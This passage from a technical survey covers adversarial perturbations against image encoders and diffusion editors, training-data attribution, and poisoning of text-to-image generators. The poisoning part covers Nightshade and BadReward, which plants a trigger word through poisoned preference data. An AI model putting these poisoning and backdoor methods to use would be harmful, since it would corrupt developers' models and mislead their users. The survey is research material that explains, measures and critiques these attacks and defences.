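where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search avoids visible changes. Kos and his co-authors compared three choices of $\ell$. For the classifier objective, they trained a classifier on the latent codes and lowered its loss on the target class. The reconstruction objective compares the decoded picture $\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x^*))$ with the target's own reconstruction, using the loss that trained the autoencoder. The latent objective skips the decoder and compares only the codes:

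$$\ell_{\text{latent}}(x^*)=\lVert \mathcal{E}(x^*)-\mathcal{E}(x_t)\rVert_2.$$

The table shows the average perturbation size and the time needed to make 1,000 attacked images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers).

| Objective | Change, MNIST | Seconds, MNIST | Change, SVHN | Seconds, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 | 1.77 | 274 |
| Reconstruction | 3.68 | 734 | 2.36 | 895 |
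| Latent | 2.96 | 236 | 2.80 | 242 |

The reconstruction objective is slow because the decoder has to run at every step of the search. The classifier objective is fast but unreliable. On MNIST, the classifier assigned every attacked digit to the target class, yet many of the reconstructions showed a different digit or nothing recognisable. The classifier was 98.05% accurate on ordinary digits, but it could misclassify codes unlike its training data with high confidence, and the attack found such codes.

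On SVHN, the latent objective produced convincing zeros in about 85 of 100 reconstructions, compared with about 5 for the reconstruction objective. The gap may partly reflect the settings, because Kos and colleagues used the same $\lambda$ for both objectives although the two losses have different scales, and the latent attack changed the pictures more. In another set of 12 SVHN examples, two of the attacked inputs already looked like zeros to a viewer, so those changes were no longer small.

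They concluded that the latent objective consistently gave the best results, but in their experiment with faces, the reconstruction objective matched the target face better and needed a slightly smaller change (8.98 against 9.78). The latent objective is still the better choice when computing time is short.

An untargeted version of the attack pushed the code as far as possible from the original. It usually failed to produce a reasonable attacked picture, because the distance between codes can keep growing and soon outweighs the penalty on visible change. A fixed limit on the perturbation removes this problem.

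### The encoder's most sensitive directions

With such a limit, the attacker can work out which perturbation moves the latent code furthest. If $J$ is the encoder's Jacobian, which lists how fast each latent value changes with each pixel, a small perturbation $\eta$ shifts the code by about $J\eta$, and the squared length of that shift is

$$\lVert J\eta\rVert_2^2=\eta^\top J^\top J\,\eta.$$

Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, proved that, among small perturbations of equal Euclidean length, the best one follows the eigenvector of $J^\top J$ with the largest eigenvalue. The square roots of the eigenvalues are the singular values of $J$, and each gives the factor by which the encoder stretches a change in one direction. (The encoders in their paper output a mean and a standard deviation for each latent value, so their matrix adds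 a second term of the same form for the standard deviations.)

Suppose a picture has two pixels and the encoder's singular values are 8 and 0.5. The encoder is most sensitive to changes along (0.6, 0.8), which brighten both pixels, and least sensitive to changes along (0.8, −0.6), which brighten the first pixel and darken the second. The four perturbations below all have length 0.1.

| Change to pixel 1 | Change to pixel 2 | Shift of the latent code |
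|---|---|---|
| +0.06 | +0.08 | 0.80 |
| +0.08 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| +0.10 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0 | +0.10 | 0.64 |

Ranking pixels individually would put pixel 2 ahead of pixel 1, but changing both in the right pattern has more effect than changing either alone. A badly chosen pattern on the same two pixels has almost no effect. The attack target here is a direction, which specifies whether to raise or lower each pixel. A heat map of important pixels would leave out that information.

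The best direction also depends on how the attacker measures the size of a perturbation. Protective methods usually limit each pixel separately. With a limit of 0.1 per pixel, the best perturbation in this example brightens both pixels by 0.1, which shifts the code by 1.12.

Khan and Storkey perturbed images of handwritten digits, clothing and faces by taking a single step along the top eigenvector. The inputs looked nearly the same, but the reconstructions changed severely. They also trained autoencoders with different values of $\beta$, the weight on the part of the training loss that keeps latent codes close to a standard distribution. Raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the largest eigenvalue, so an attacker had to take larger steps to do the same damage, but it also made the reconstructions blurrier.

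Their second robustness score, the entropy of the eigenvalues, is harder to interpret. They treat a high value as a sign that a few directions dominate, but if the eigenvalues are scaled to add up to 1, entropy is highest when all directions are equally sensitive. Without that scaling, the score mixes the size of the eigenvalues with how evenly they are spread. The largest eigenvalue is a clearer guide.

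For Stable Diffusion 1, the encoder's Jacobian has 16,384 × 786,432 entries, or about 12.9 billion. An attacker can find its top direction without writing out the matrix, by starting with a random perturbation and repeatedly multiplying it by $J$ and then $J^\top$. In practice, the attacker can instead use projected gradient descent to increase the distance between the latent codes of the original and perturbed images, which also accounts for changes in the Jacobian as the image changes. *DCT-Shield* (2025), a paper on protecting images by perturbing their frequency components, lists EditShield as a method that does this to protect photographs from editing.

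### Disrupting face editors

A person who wants to protect a photograph doesn't know which edit someone will ask for. Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, dealt with this problem for networks that change a face's expression, hair colour or age. If $G(x,c)$ is the network's output for photograph $x$ and edit $c$, such as "blond hair", they look for the perturbation that maximises

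$$\lVert G(x+\eta,c)-G(x,c)\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\eta_i|\le r \text{ for every pixel } i.$$

The gradient of this distance is zero at the start, so one version of the attack begins with a small random change. To cover several edits with one perturbation, the attack either uses a different $c$ at each step or adds up the distances for every $c$.

Ruiz and colleagues counted a disruption as successful if the measured distance was at least 0.05, a level at which they saw very noticeable distortions. With a limit of 0.05 per pixel, a single gradient step disrupted every output of StarGAN, which edits hair colour, gender and age, but none from GANimation, which edits expressions. Twenty smaller steps raised GANimation's rate to 34.9%, and doubling the limit raised it to 93.9%. The average distance for the 34.9% result was 0.046, just under the threshold, so a slightly lower threshold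 could have given a much higher rate. Even so, the two networks differ widely in how easily they can be disrupted, and an attack that works on one face editor may do little to another.

### PhotoGuard's two attacks on Stable Diffusion

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, applied the same idea to diffusion models. Their system, PhotoGuard, comes in two versions that act on different parts of the generator. The encoder attack gives the photograph a latent close to that of another image, such as a plain grey one:

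$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(x_{\text{target}})\rVert_2^2.$$

This is the latent objective that Kos and his co-authors used, with a fixed limit of 16/255 per pixel in place of the penalty. The diffusion attack measures the finished edit instead. If $f$ is the whole editing process, it solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert f(x+\delta)-x_{\text{target}}\rVert_2^2.$$

The two attacks can damage an edit in different ways. In one example, the prompt is for a wedding and the photograph shows two men watching tennis. After the encoder attack, the edit no longer fits the photograph and looks unrealistic, but the men still wear wedding suits because the denoiser still follows the prompt. After the diffusion attack, the suits disappear as well.

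Both attacks take 200 steps of projected gradient descent. Each step of the encoder attack runs one forward and one backward pass through the encoder, whereas each step of the diffusion attack generates an edited image and backpropagates through the process that made it. Backpropagating through the whole process didn't fit on a GPU with 40 GB of memory, so Salman and colleagues backpropagated through only a few denoising steps.

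They tested both attacks on 60 edits by Stable Diffusion 1.5, comparing the edits of protected and unprotected pictures. In the table, a higher Fréchet inception distance (FID) means that two sets of pictures differ more, and structural similarity is 1 for identical pictures.

| Perturbation | FID | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same strength | 82.6 | 0.75 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 |
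| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 |

The random-noise row is the right baseline. Edits of the pictures with random noise looked almost identical to edits of unprotected pictures, yet their FID was 82.6, so a large part of each attack's score doesn't reflect real damage. Sixty pictures are also very few for FID, so the order of the three rows is more trustworthy than the exact gaps. Structural similarity gives the same order.

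For each picture, Salman and colleagues searched for a seed that gave a realistic edit of the unprotected version, then used the same seed for the protected one. This rules out the seed as the cause of the damage to the edit. However, someone trying to misuse a protected photograph can try many seeds and keep the best result, and the experiment doesn't show how often that would succeed.

### AdvDM and the training loss

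PhotoGuard protects a picture from being edited, but artists also worry that someone will use their paintings to teach a generator their style. One common way to do this is textual inversion, in which a user trains a vector for a made-up word on a handful of pictures without changing the generator's weights. The user can then put the word in a prompt to get that style or object. *Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvDM, which is designed to disrupt this process.

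In AdvDM, a perturbation succeeds if it makes the picture improbable under the diffusion model. Nobody can compute that probability directly, so AdvDM raises the denoiser's training loss on the perturbed picture. At each step, the program draws new noise, computes the gradient of the loss and moves every pixel by 1/255 in the direction that raises the loss. Repeating this over many steps approximates an average over noise draws and noise levels.

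The argument linking this loss to the picture's probability has a gap. For a probability $p_\theta(x)$, the full training loss is an upper bound,

$$-\log p_\theta(x)\le L(x),$$

so raising $L$ doesn't guarantee that the probability has fallen. Whether AdvDM works is therefore a question for experiments.

The main experiment used photographs of cats, sheep and aeroplanes in groups of five. Liang and colleagues trained a new word on each group and generated 50 pictures with it. For aeroplanes, the FID between the generated and training pictures rose from 39.2 without protection to 169.7 with AdvDM. A smaller experiment on 100 aeroplane pictures tested different limits on the perturbation.

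| Limit per pixel | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 54.0 | 0.659 |
| 2/255 | 54.5 | 0.295 |
| 4/255 | 116.8 | 0.090 |
| 8/255 | 186.1 | 0.037 |
| 16/255 | 217.1 | 0.015 |
| 32/255 | 240.3 | 0.001 |

At a limit of 2/255, the attack appears ineffective when measured by FID, but it cuts precision by more than half. Above 8/255, the perturbation becomes much easier to see while the scores change less. The procedure compares generated pictures with the perturbed training pictures, so at the highest limits some of the rise in FID may come from noise in the training pictures.

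On an RTX A4000, a workstation graphics card, AdvDM took 1.8 seconds per 256-by-256-pixel picture with 10 steps, 6.3 seconds with 40, and 166.6 seconds with 1,000. The FID was 123 with 10 steps and 186 with 40, but rose only to 212 with 1,000. Each step involves just one noise level, so the program never has to backpropagate through a whole generation.

### Evidence that the image encoder is the weak part

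AdvDM's objective measures the denoiser's errors, but the perturbation reaches the denoiser through the encoder, so either part could be responsible for the damage. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* that the encoder is responsible, and give three kinds of evidence.

They first compared the size of the perturbation before and after encoding. After they scaled pixels and latents to a common range, the largest change in the latent could be ten times the largest change in the pixels. This held for AdvDM, PhotoGuard and a third method, Mist. The encoder therefore stretches these perturbations, much as in the example with a singular value of 8.

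They then encoded the protected pictures and decoded them without running the denoiser. The results had the same distorted colours, blur or target pattern as the edits. So the encoder alone can account for the kind of damage seen in the edits, though an editor that stays close to its input would pass on a damaged latent whether or not its denoiser was robust.

In the most direct test, Xue and colleagues bypassed the encoder and perturbed the latent itself, using the gradient to raise the denoiser's loss. They allowed a change nearly ten times the usual pixel limit, about as large as the changes that attacks through the encoder produce in the latent. The denoiser's noise predictions were still reasonable. Xue and colleagues suggest that the random noise in the denoiser's input makes it hard to attack.

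If the denoiser contributes little to the attack, its gradient may not be worth computing. By the chain rule, the exact gradient of the loss includes the denoiser's own Jacobian, which is expensive to backpropagate through and unstable at low noise levels. Score distillation, a technique from generating 3D objects with image models, leaves this factor out:

$$\nabla_x L\approx\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lambda(t)\left(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\epsilon\big)\right],$$

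where $z_t$ is the noisy latent and $\lambda(t)$ is a weight for each noise level. The denoiser still runs forwards to predict the noise, but the backward pass goes only through the encoder. Xue and colleagues report that this halves the memory and doubles the speed.

A later comparison found that leaving out the denoiser's Jacobian made almost no difference to the damage. *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) measured the FID of edits against clean pictures, with perturbations limited to 16/255. The FID was 166 without protection, 297 with AdvDM and 299 with the score distillation version, which omits the Jacobian.

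In the same comparison, PhotoGuard had an FID of 375 and Mist 372. Both push the picture towards a chosen target, which AdvDM does not. Xue and colleagues used only PhotoGuard's encoder attack, because its diffusion attack needed too much computation and requires knowing the editing procedure in advance. These scores support attacking the encoder, but FID may also be higher for any method that adds the same artificial pattern to every picture.

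Xue and colleagues also found that lowering the training loss protects pictures, just as raising it does. In theory, lowering the loss should help the generator, but in practice it blurs the edits. The perturbation is also harder to see because it follows edges already in the picture. By FID the damage was smaller, at 221 for AdvDM and 231 for score distillation, but a blurred edit may still be useless to the person who wanted it. An attacker can use the gradient of the training loss to find a damaging direction, but a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean a worse edit.

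PhotoGuard's diffusion attack did more damage than its encoder attack at the same limit. This is compatible with the claim that the denoiser hardly matters, because the diffusion attack also reaches the denoiser through the encoder. The encoder lets a faint perturbation cause a large shift in the latent. The denoiser's gradient does little without that shift, but including the denoiser in the objective can steer the shift so that it also overrides the prompt.

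### Generators without an image encoder

Some diffusion models work directly on pixels and have no encoder to attack. If the encoder is the weak part, attacks on these models should fail. Xue and Chen tested this by raising the training loss of three latent diffusion models and three pixel-space ones. The table gives the FID of edits made from clean and attacked pictures. It omits Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose results were nearly identical to those of 1.4. The last column gives the rise in LPIPS, a measure of visible difference, at the higher limit.

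| Generator | Works on | FID, clean | FID at 4/255 | FID at 16/255 | LPIPS rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latents | 44 | 114 | 225 | 0.46 |
| DiT-256 | Latents | 131 | 167 | 220 | 0.26 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 0.05 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 1 | Pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 | 0.01 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 2 | Pixels | 85 | 87 | 86 | 0.06 |

At 16/255, the FID rose by 181 for Stable Diffusion and by no more than 2 for any pixel-space model. FID is less sensitive for the models that started with high values, but LPIPS gives the same result. Xue and Chen also tried an end-to-end attack that measures the finished edit, and it failed on pixel-space models too, so the training loss was not the only obstacle.

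The models differ in training data and design as well as in where they work, so this isn't a perfectly controlled test. DiT helps narrow down the cause because it was also vulnerable, even though its denoiser is a transformer instead of a U-Net. Its FID rose by only 89, but it was already 131 on clean pictures, so the smaller rise doesn't show that transformers are more robust. Both vulnerable designs have an image encoder.

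Generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 combine a transformer with an image encoder, as DiT does, so they may share the weakness. However, their encoders differ from the one in Stable Diffusion 1, and a perturbation that exploits one encoder's sensitive directions may not exploit another's.

### Noise levels for editing and for fine-tuning

An attack that uses the denoiser also has to choose the noise levels at which to measure its errors. When a perturbation shifts the clean latent by $\Delta z_0$, the noisy latent at level $t$ shifts by

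$$\Delta z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\Delta z_0.$$

Suppose a perturbation shifts one latent value by 0.8. At a low noise level with $\bar\alpha_t=0.81$, the shift becomes 0.72, which is larger than the noise's standard deviation of 0.44. At a high noise level with $\bar\alpha_t=0.04$, the shift is only 0.16 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.98, so the perturbation is almost hidden.

The noise levels that matter depend on how someone will use the picture. Ordinary image-to-image editing starts from an intermediate noise level, so the levels above it never occur. A light edit starts at a low level, where the perturbation is prominent. A heavy edit starts at a high level, where the noise hides much of the perturbation but also removes much of the original picture, leaving less of it to misuse.

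Inpainting is different because the program replaces one region and keeps the rest. The new content may start from almost pure noise, so the noisiest steps, which determine its layout, matter too. The perturbation has to affect these steps through the surrounding picture. If the program discards the pixels inside the edited region, any perturbation there is lost. An owner who can't predict the region therefore has to protect the whole picture, especially the parts likely to remain, such as the face. *DCT-Shield* lists DiffusionGuard as a method for protecting images against inpainting and classifies it as an attack on the denoiser.

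Training on a picture, as in textual inversion, involves every noise level because the program draws a new one at each step. AdvDM averages over all levels, so it suits this case, whereas an attack on one editing procedure might cover only some of them.

DreamBooth, another way to teach a generator a person or object, also changes the generator's weights, so a perturbation computed on the original weights has to keep working as they change. *Anti-DreamBooth* (2023) describes how to perturb a user's photographs so that any DreamBooth model trained on them produces poor pictures of that person.

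The method assumes that every photograph in the training set carries a perturbation. In a test with four training photographs, it was still effective when two were clean, but it weakened as more were clean. This is a serious limit for anyone whose unprotected photographs are already online. The problem doesn't arise when protecting a single photograph from editing, since the editing program works from that photograph alone.

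An objective that works against editing can fail against imitation. Xue and colleagues note that PhotoGuard's encoder attack works well against image-to-image editing but needs a carefully redesigned target image to work against textual inversion. In *Mist*, Liang and Wu (2023) found that earlier perturbations generally transferred poorly between methods of imitation. They report that combining the distance to a target latent with the denoiser's training loss made the protection more transferable. The choice between encoder and denoiser therefore depends partly on which use the owner wants to prevent. Attacking the encoder takes little compute and can be enough against a known kind of editing, but an owner who doesn't know what someone will do with the picture has more reason to attack both.

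### How long the protection lasts

A protected picture has to keep its perturbation after the owner shares it. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary changes such as cropping, rotation or filters may make PhotoGuard ineffective. Ruiz and colleagues found that blurring could defeat a simple disruption of face editors if its maker hadn't planned for blurring. AdvDM did better in its own tests, where compression and other simple processing removed only part of the effect.

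Purification, in which another model tries to remove the perturbation, is a greater threat. Xue and Chen report that a strong pixel-space diffusion model removed most of the effect of every method they tested, including PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist. This follows from their earlier result that a perturbation designed to exploit an image encoder has little effect on a model without one, which leaves that model able to restore the picture.

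A stronger perturbation survives processing better but is easier to see. *DCT-Shield* says that earlier methods can resist JPEG compression better only by adding visible noise. An artist may not accept that noise in a finished painting.

Newer generators also threaten this protection, because an owner can't update a picture that someone has already downloaded. The protective methods were mostly tested on Stable Diffusion and other generators from 2023 or earlier. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that existing methods fail on some image editors. It draws on techniques for attacking proprietary models from the outside, which matter because an owner can't compute gradients for a commercial editor with hidden weights.

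Salman and colleagues offer two answers to these problems. First, protective methods could use techniques from earlier research on classifiers, which produced perturbations that survive many kinds of processing. They also propose that companies that develop generators offer a service that protects pictures against their own models, and train later models to respond to the old perturbations in the same way. They consider this necessary because no perturbation transfers perfectly to every future model. In earlier work on facial recognition, waiting for a newer model was often enough to defeat similar protection.

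*Anti-DreamBooth* likewise suggests that its weakness with clean photographs would matter less if all social media platforms applied the protection and lawmakers supported it. Both proposals depend on companies cooperating. A developer could make protective perturbations last on its own service by training its models to respect them, but someone could still edit the same picture with another generator.

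## Finding influential training images

A photo owner who perturbs a few pictures controls only those, while a large generator's training set may hold hundreds of millions of others. Data attribution is the search for the training images whose removal would most change what a finished generator produces. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters images before training, so they have to predict how those images will affect the generator.

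### Leave-one-out retraining and influence functions

The most direct test of a training image is to train the generator again without it. Let $V(x;\theta)$ be a number measured on a generated picture $x$, such as the denoiser's loss on it, for a model with weights $\theta$. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) defines the leave-one-out effect of training image $i$ in a set $D$ as

$$\Delta_i(x) = V(x;\theta_{D\setminus i}) - V(x;\theta_D).$$

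If retraining the generator without a training image raises the loss on $x$, that image helped the generator produce $x$. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of training the first Stable Diffusion at about $600,000. At that price, testing 1,000 training images one by one would cost about $600 million.

Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. If the weights minimise the average loss over $N$ images, giving image $j$ slightly less weight moves the minimum slightly. The size and direction of the move depend on the gradient of that image's loss $\ell$ and on the Hessian $H$, the table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves. Extending the small move to a complete removal gives

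$$\Delta_j(x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla V(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(x_j).$$

Suppose a model has two weights and 1,000 training images, and the average loss has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second. The gradient of $V$ for the generated picture is (1, 1). Two of the training images compare as follows:

| Image | Gradient | Product with (1, 1) | Product using $H^{-1}$ | Predicted rise in loss |
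|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.0020 |

Image A has the larger gradient, but the rest of the training set tightly constrains the first weight, so removing A hardly changes it. The second weight is much less constrained, which makes B four times as influential.

The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, but deep networks don't meet this condition. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) cites evidence that influence estimates for such networks are brittle, changing with the network's hyperparameters. The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For a small generator with 38.3 million weights, it would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, so every practical method replaces it with something smaller.

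### TRAK, D-TRAK and a gradient that shouldn't work

TRAK, a method designed for classifiers, multiplies each image's gradient by a random matrix to shorten it. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, applied it to diffusion models and reduced gradients of 35.7 million numbers to 32,768. If $\phi(x)$ is the shortened gradient and $\Phi$ the table of shortened gradients for all training images, the score of training image $n$ is

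$$\tau_n = \phi(x)^\top\big(\Phi^\top\Phi\big)^{-1}\phi(x_n).$$

This is the influence formula with $\Phi^\top\Phi$ in place of the Hessian.

To test the scores, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data. For each model, they add up the scores of its training images to predict how its loss on the generated picture will rank among the models, then measure the actual loss. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured losses. It is 100% if the predicted order is perfect and about zero if the predictions are no better than random. Zheng and colleagues trained three models on each subset and averaged their losses, because models trained on the same images can still differ by chance.

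Their alternative, D-TRAK, changes the function whose gradient goes into $\phi$. TRAK uses the denoiser's training loss, $\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$. D-TRAK leaves out the true noise and uses $\lVert\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$, the squared size of the prediction, which doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right. The table gives the LDS for generated pictures. CIFAR-2 has two of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and the ArtBench rows are for Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on paintings in two or five styles.

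| Training images | CLIP similarity | TRAK, 100 noise levels | D-TRAK, 10 noise levels | D-TRAK, 100 noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 4.0% | 15.9% | 18.8% | 25.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.7% | 10.3% | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| ArtBench-2 | 8.7% | 20.0% | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| ArtBench-5 | 6.6% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 23.9% |

D-TRAK did better than TRAK while using a tenth as many noise levels. Similarity between CLIP's image vectors predicted influence poorly, so the training images that most resemble a generated picture are often not the ones that influenced it most. Even at its best, D-TRAK was far from ranking training images reliably by influence.

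Zheng and colleagues call their choice of gradient theoretically unjustified and say that they can't fully explain its success. The two gradients are

$$2(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon)^\top\nabla\epsilon_\theta \quad\text{for TRAK and}\quad 2\,\epsilon_\theta^\top\nabla\epsilon_\theta \quad\text{for D-TRAK.}$$

The D-TRAK paper suggests that its method keeps more of the information in $\nabla\epsilon_\theta$, the gradient of the predicted noise with respect to the weights. If the true noise at one position is 0.90 and the denoiser predicts 0.88, TRAK multiplies this gradient by −0.02 and D-TRAK multiplies it by 0.88. If the prediction is 0.92, TRAK's factor changes sign, while D-TRAK's only rises to 0.92. Results from blending the predicted and true noise in different proportions fit this explanation. The LDS was lowest for the blend that equals TRAK and rose in both directions, even towards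 the version that uses only the true noise. The paper notes a similar finding in attacks on classifiers, where gradients of other functions can work better than the gradient of the training loss.

Removing the images D-TRAK chose also changed the generated pictures more than removing TRAK's choices did. Zheng and colleagues removed the 1,000 images each method scored highest, retrained the model and regenerated 60 pictures from the same seeds. On CIFAR-2, the median CLIP similarity to the original pictures was 0.881 with D-TRAK's choices removed and 0.943 with TRAK's. On ArtBench-2, it was 0.769 with D-TRAK's and 0.840 with TRAK's. However, 1,000 images are a fifth of CIFAR-2, so this test is weak evidence about the effect of removing only a few.

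### A closer approximation to the Hessian

D-TRAK's success might mean that the theoretically correct gradient is a bad guide to influence, or only that TRAK approximates the Hessian too crudely. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for the second explanation. It approximates the Hessian with K-FAC, which treats each layer separately and represents its part of the Hessian with two small matrices, one from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces 10¹² entries with two million.

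With K-FAC and the correct loss, influence functions had a higher LDS than both TRAK and D-TRAK in every setting tested. They were also less sensitive to the damping factor, a small number added to the matrix to make it invertible. TRAK and D-TRAK need a well-chosen value, and finding one means retraining many models, which attribution is supposed to avoid. Scoring CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for 200 generated pictures took about 41 hours with influence functions on one A100 graphics processor, compared with about 15 for TRAK.

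When Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried to predict changes in a bound on a picture's log-probability, the gradient of the training loss still worked better than the gradient of the bound itself. Influence functions also overestimated the size of the change in loss from removing images. They predicted that removal would lower the loss about as often as raise it, but it nearly always raised it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that the method can identify important images but can't yet predict the numerical effect of removing them.

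They also found that removing training images has less effect as the training set grows. Above a certain size, models trained on different random halves of the data assigned almost the same probability to generated pictures, and produced nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise. The remaining images evidently contained what the models would have learned from the missing ones. Similarly, removing one word from a prompt can have little effect if another word repeats its meaning.

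### Unlearning the generated picture

*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) reverses the procedure. The program makes the model forget the generated picture $\hat x$, then checks which training images the model has become worse at denoising. Raising the loss on $\hat x$ without any restraint would damage unrelated concepts too, so the update uses the Fisher information matrix $F$, another substitute for the Hessian, to protect them:

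$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\nabla L(\hat x,\theta), \qquad \tau_n = L(x_n,\theta')-L(x_n,\theta).$$

For a small step size $\alpha$, the score is approximately

$$\tau_n \approx \frac{\alpha}{N}\,\nabla L(x_n,\theta)^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla L(\hat x,\theta),$$

which has the same form as the influence function. The difference is that the program measures the new loss on each training image instead of estimating it from a gradient.

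In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) report that a refined attribution method takes two hours to search a training set of 100,000 images for those that influenced one generated picture. At that rate, a set of 600 million would take about 500 days. They therefore used this slow method to produce training examples for a fast one. For each of 5,000 generated pictures, they ranked 10,000 candidate training images by influence, then trained a small network to place influential images close to the generated picture in a vector space. Searching that space takes a few seconds.

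Wang and colleagues applied the fast method to Stable Diffusion and its LAION training data, which they describe as the first successful use and evaluation of attribution on a model of that scale. They could run the retraining test only on a smaller generator, removing the top 500, 1,000 or 4,000 images from its training set of 100,000 captioned photographs. For Stable Diffusion, they tested whether the fast method's ranking agreed with the slow method's. Neither result shows what Stable Diffusion would generate if it had been trained without the top-ranked images.

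In the test on the smaller generator, caption similarity identified influential images better than visual similarity did before the fast method was trained. Training reversed that order, and combining the two worked best. An attacker who has only captions may therefore still learn something about which images shape a concept.

### Concept sparsity and Nightshade

Shan and colleagues use captions in this way. Earlier poisoning attacks on classifiers typically had to poison 5% to 20% of the training set, which would mean tens of millions of images for a large generator. They argue that an attacker needs to outweigh only the images for one concept, and that each concept makes up a very small share of the data, a property they call concept sparsity.

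More than 92% of the nouns in LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned images, appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions. A second count also included images for related words, meaning those whose vectors from CLIP's text encoder are close together.

| Concept | Captions with the word | Approximate number of images | Including related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.22% | 1,320,000 | 10,140,000 |
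| Dragon | 0.049% | 294,000 | 624,000 |
| Sculpture | 0.032% | 192,000 | 5,880,000 |
| Anime | 0.027% | 162,000 | 216,000 |
| Alien | 0.0087% | 52,000 | 72,000 |

"Sculpture" and "anime" are about equally common, but "sculpture" has 27 times as many images once related words are included. If related images help to preserve a concept, "anime" should be easier to poison.

The simplest attack pairs captions about one concept with pictures of another, such as dog captions with cat pictures. Shan and colleagues tried this on four text-to-image generators, including Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), and found that 500 to 1,000 pairs could corrupt a concept. But anyone who looks at the pairs can see the mismatch, and automatic filters can remove them.

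Nightshade needs fewer images and hides the mismatch between image and caption. Ordinary pictures of a concept differ in caption, composition and visual features, so their effects on the weights partly cancel. Nightshade selects and optimises its images to reduce these differences, so that they all move the weights in much the same direction. Each image looks like an ordinary picture that fits its caption, but a faint perturbation shifts its features towards those of another concept. The attacker computes the perturbation on an openly available generator, without access to the one under attack.

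With 50 optimised images, an attack on SDXL was very likely to make it draw cows for prompts that mentioned cars. Fewer than 100 could give an attacker complete control over a prompt's output. Poisoning "fantasy art" also affected "dragon" and the name of a fantasy artist, so a user couldn't avoid the damage by choosing a related word. About 250 separate attacks on different prompts left SDXL unable to generate meaningful pictures at all.

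Concept sparsity alone can't explain such small numbers of poisoned images. The paper says each concept has thousands of images, but its own figure of 0.1% for "dog" is 600,000 images. The ratio of poisoned to clean images depends heavily on how the developer trains the generator. If a developer updates an existing generator with 100,000 new images and 0.1% of them show dogs, 100 poisoned images are mixed with only 100 clean ones. In a full training run on LAION-Aesthetic, they would be mixed with 600,000. A count of poisoned images therefore means little without the number of clean images of the same concept in that round of training.

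Shan and colleagues propose Nightshade to deter developers who ignore requests not to use someone's work. This differs from protecting one artist's style against fine-tuning, where the protected pictures may make up most of a training set of 10 to 20 images.

### Poisoning the preference data

Many developers now tune generators on human preferences after the main training. Annotators see two pictures for the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer can then train a reward model to predict these choices and use its scores to adjust the generator, or adjust the generator directly on the chosen and rejected pictures. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 14 generators and found that every one with a public technical report since August 2025 used preference tuning.

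Such tuning can weaken an earlier attack. In one example with Stable Diffusion 3.5, tuning on clean preferences gradually reduced the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data. Duan and colleagues therefore asked whether an attacker could target the preference data instead. Their attack, BadReward, is meant to make a generator add an unrequested feature whenever a prompt contains a certain word, without affecting its output for other prompts. The poisoned pictures look normal and fit their prompts, so annotators can reasonably choose them.

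The table shows how often the unrequested feature appeared when 2% of the preference data was poisoned. Three vision-language models judged the pictures by majority vote. The Nightshade column is for poisoned fine-tuning data, and the last two columns give BadReward's results for the two kinds of preference tuning.

| Word and added feature | Generator | No attack | Nightshade | Direct tuning | Reward model |
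|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit, strawberry | SDXL | 9.4% | 90.6% | 78.9% | 85.9% |
| Fruit, strawberry | SD 3.5 | 6.3% | 93.8% | 96.9% | 89.8% |
| CEO, bald | SDXL | 4.8% | 75.0% | 53.9% | 62.5% |
| CEO, bald | SD 3.5 | 9.4% | 67.2% | 92.2% | 64.8% |
| Cat, anime style | SDXL | 3.9% | 50.0% | 82.8% | 53.1% |
| Cat, anime style | SD 3.5 | 0.0% | 52.3% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

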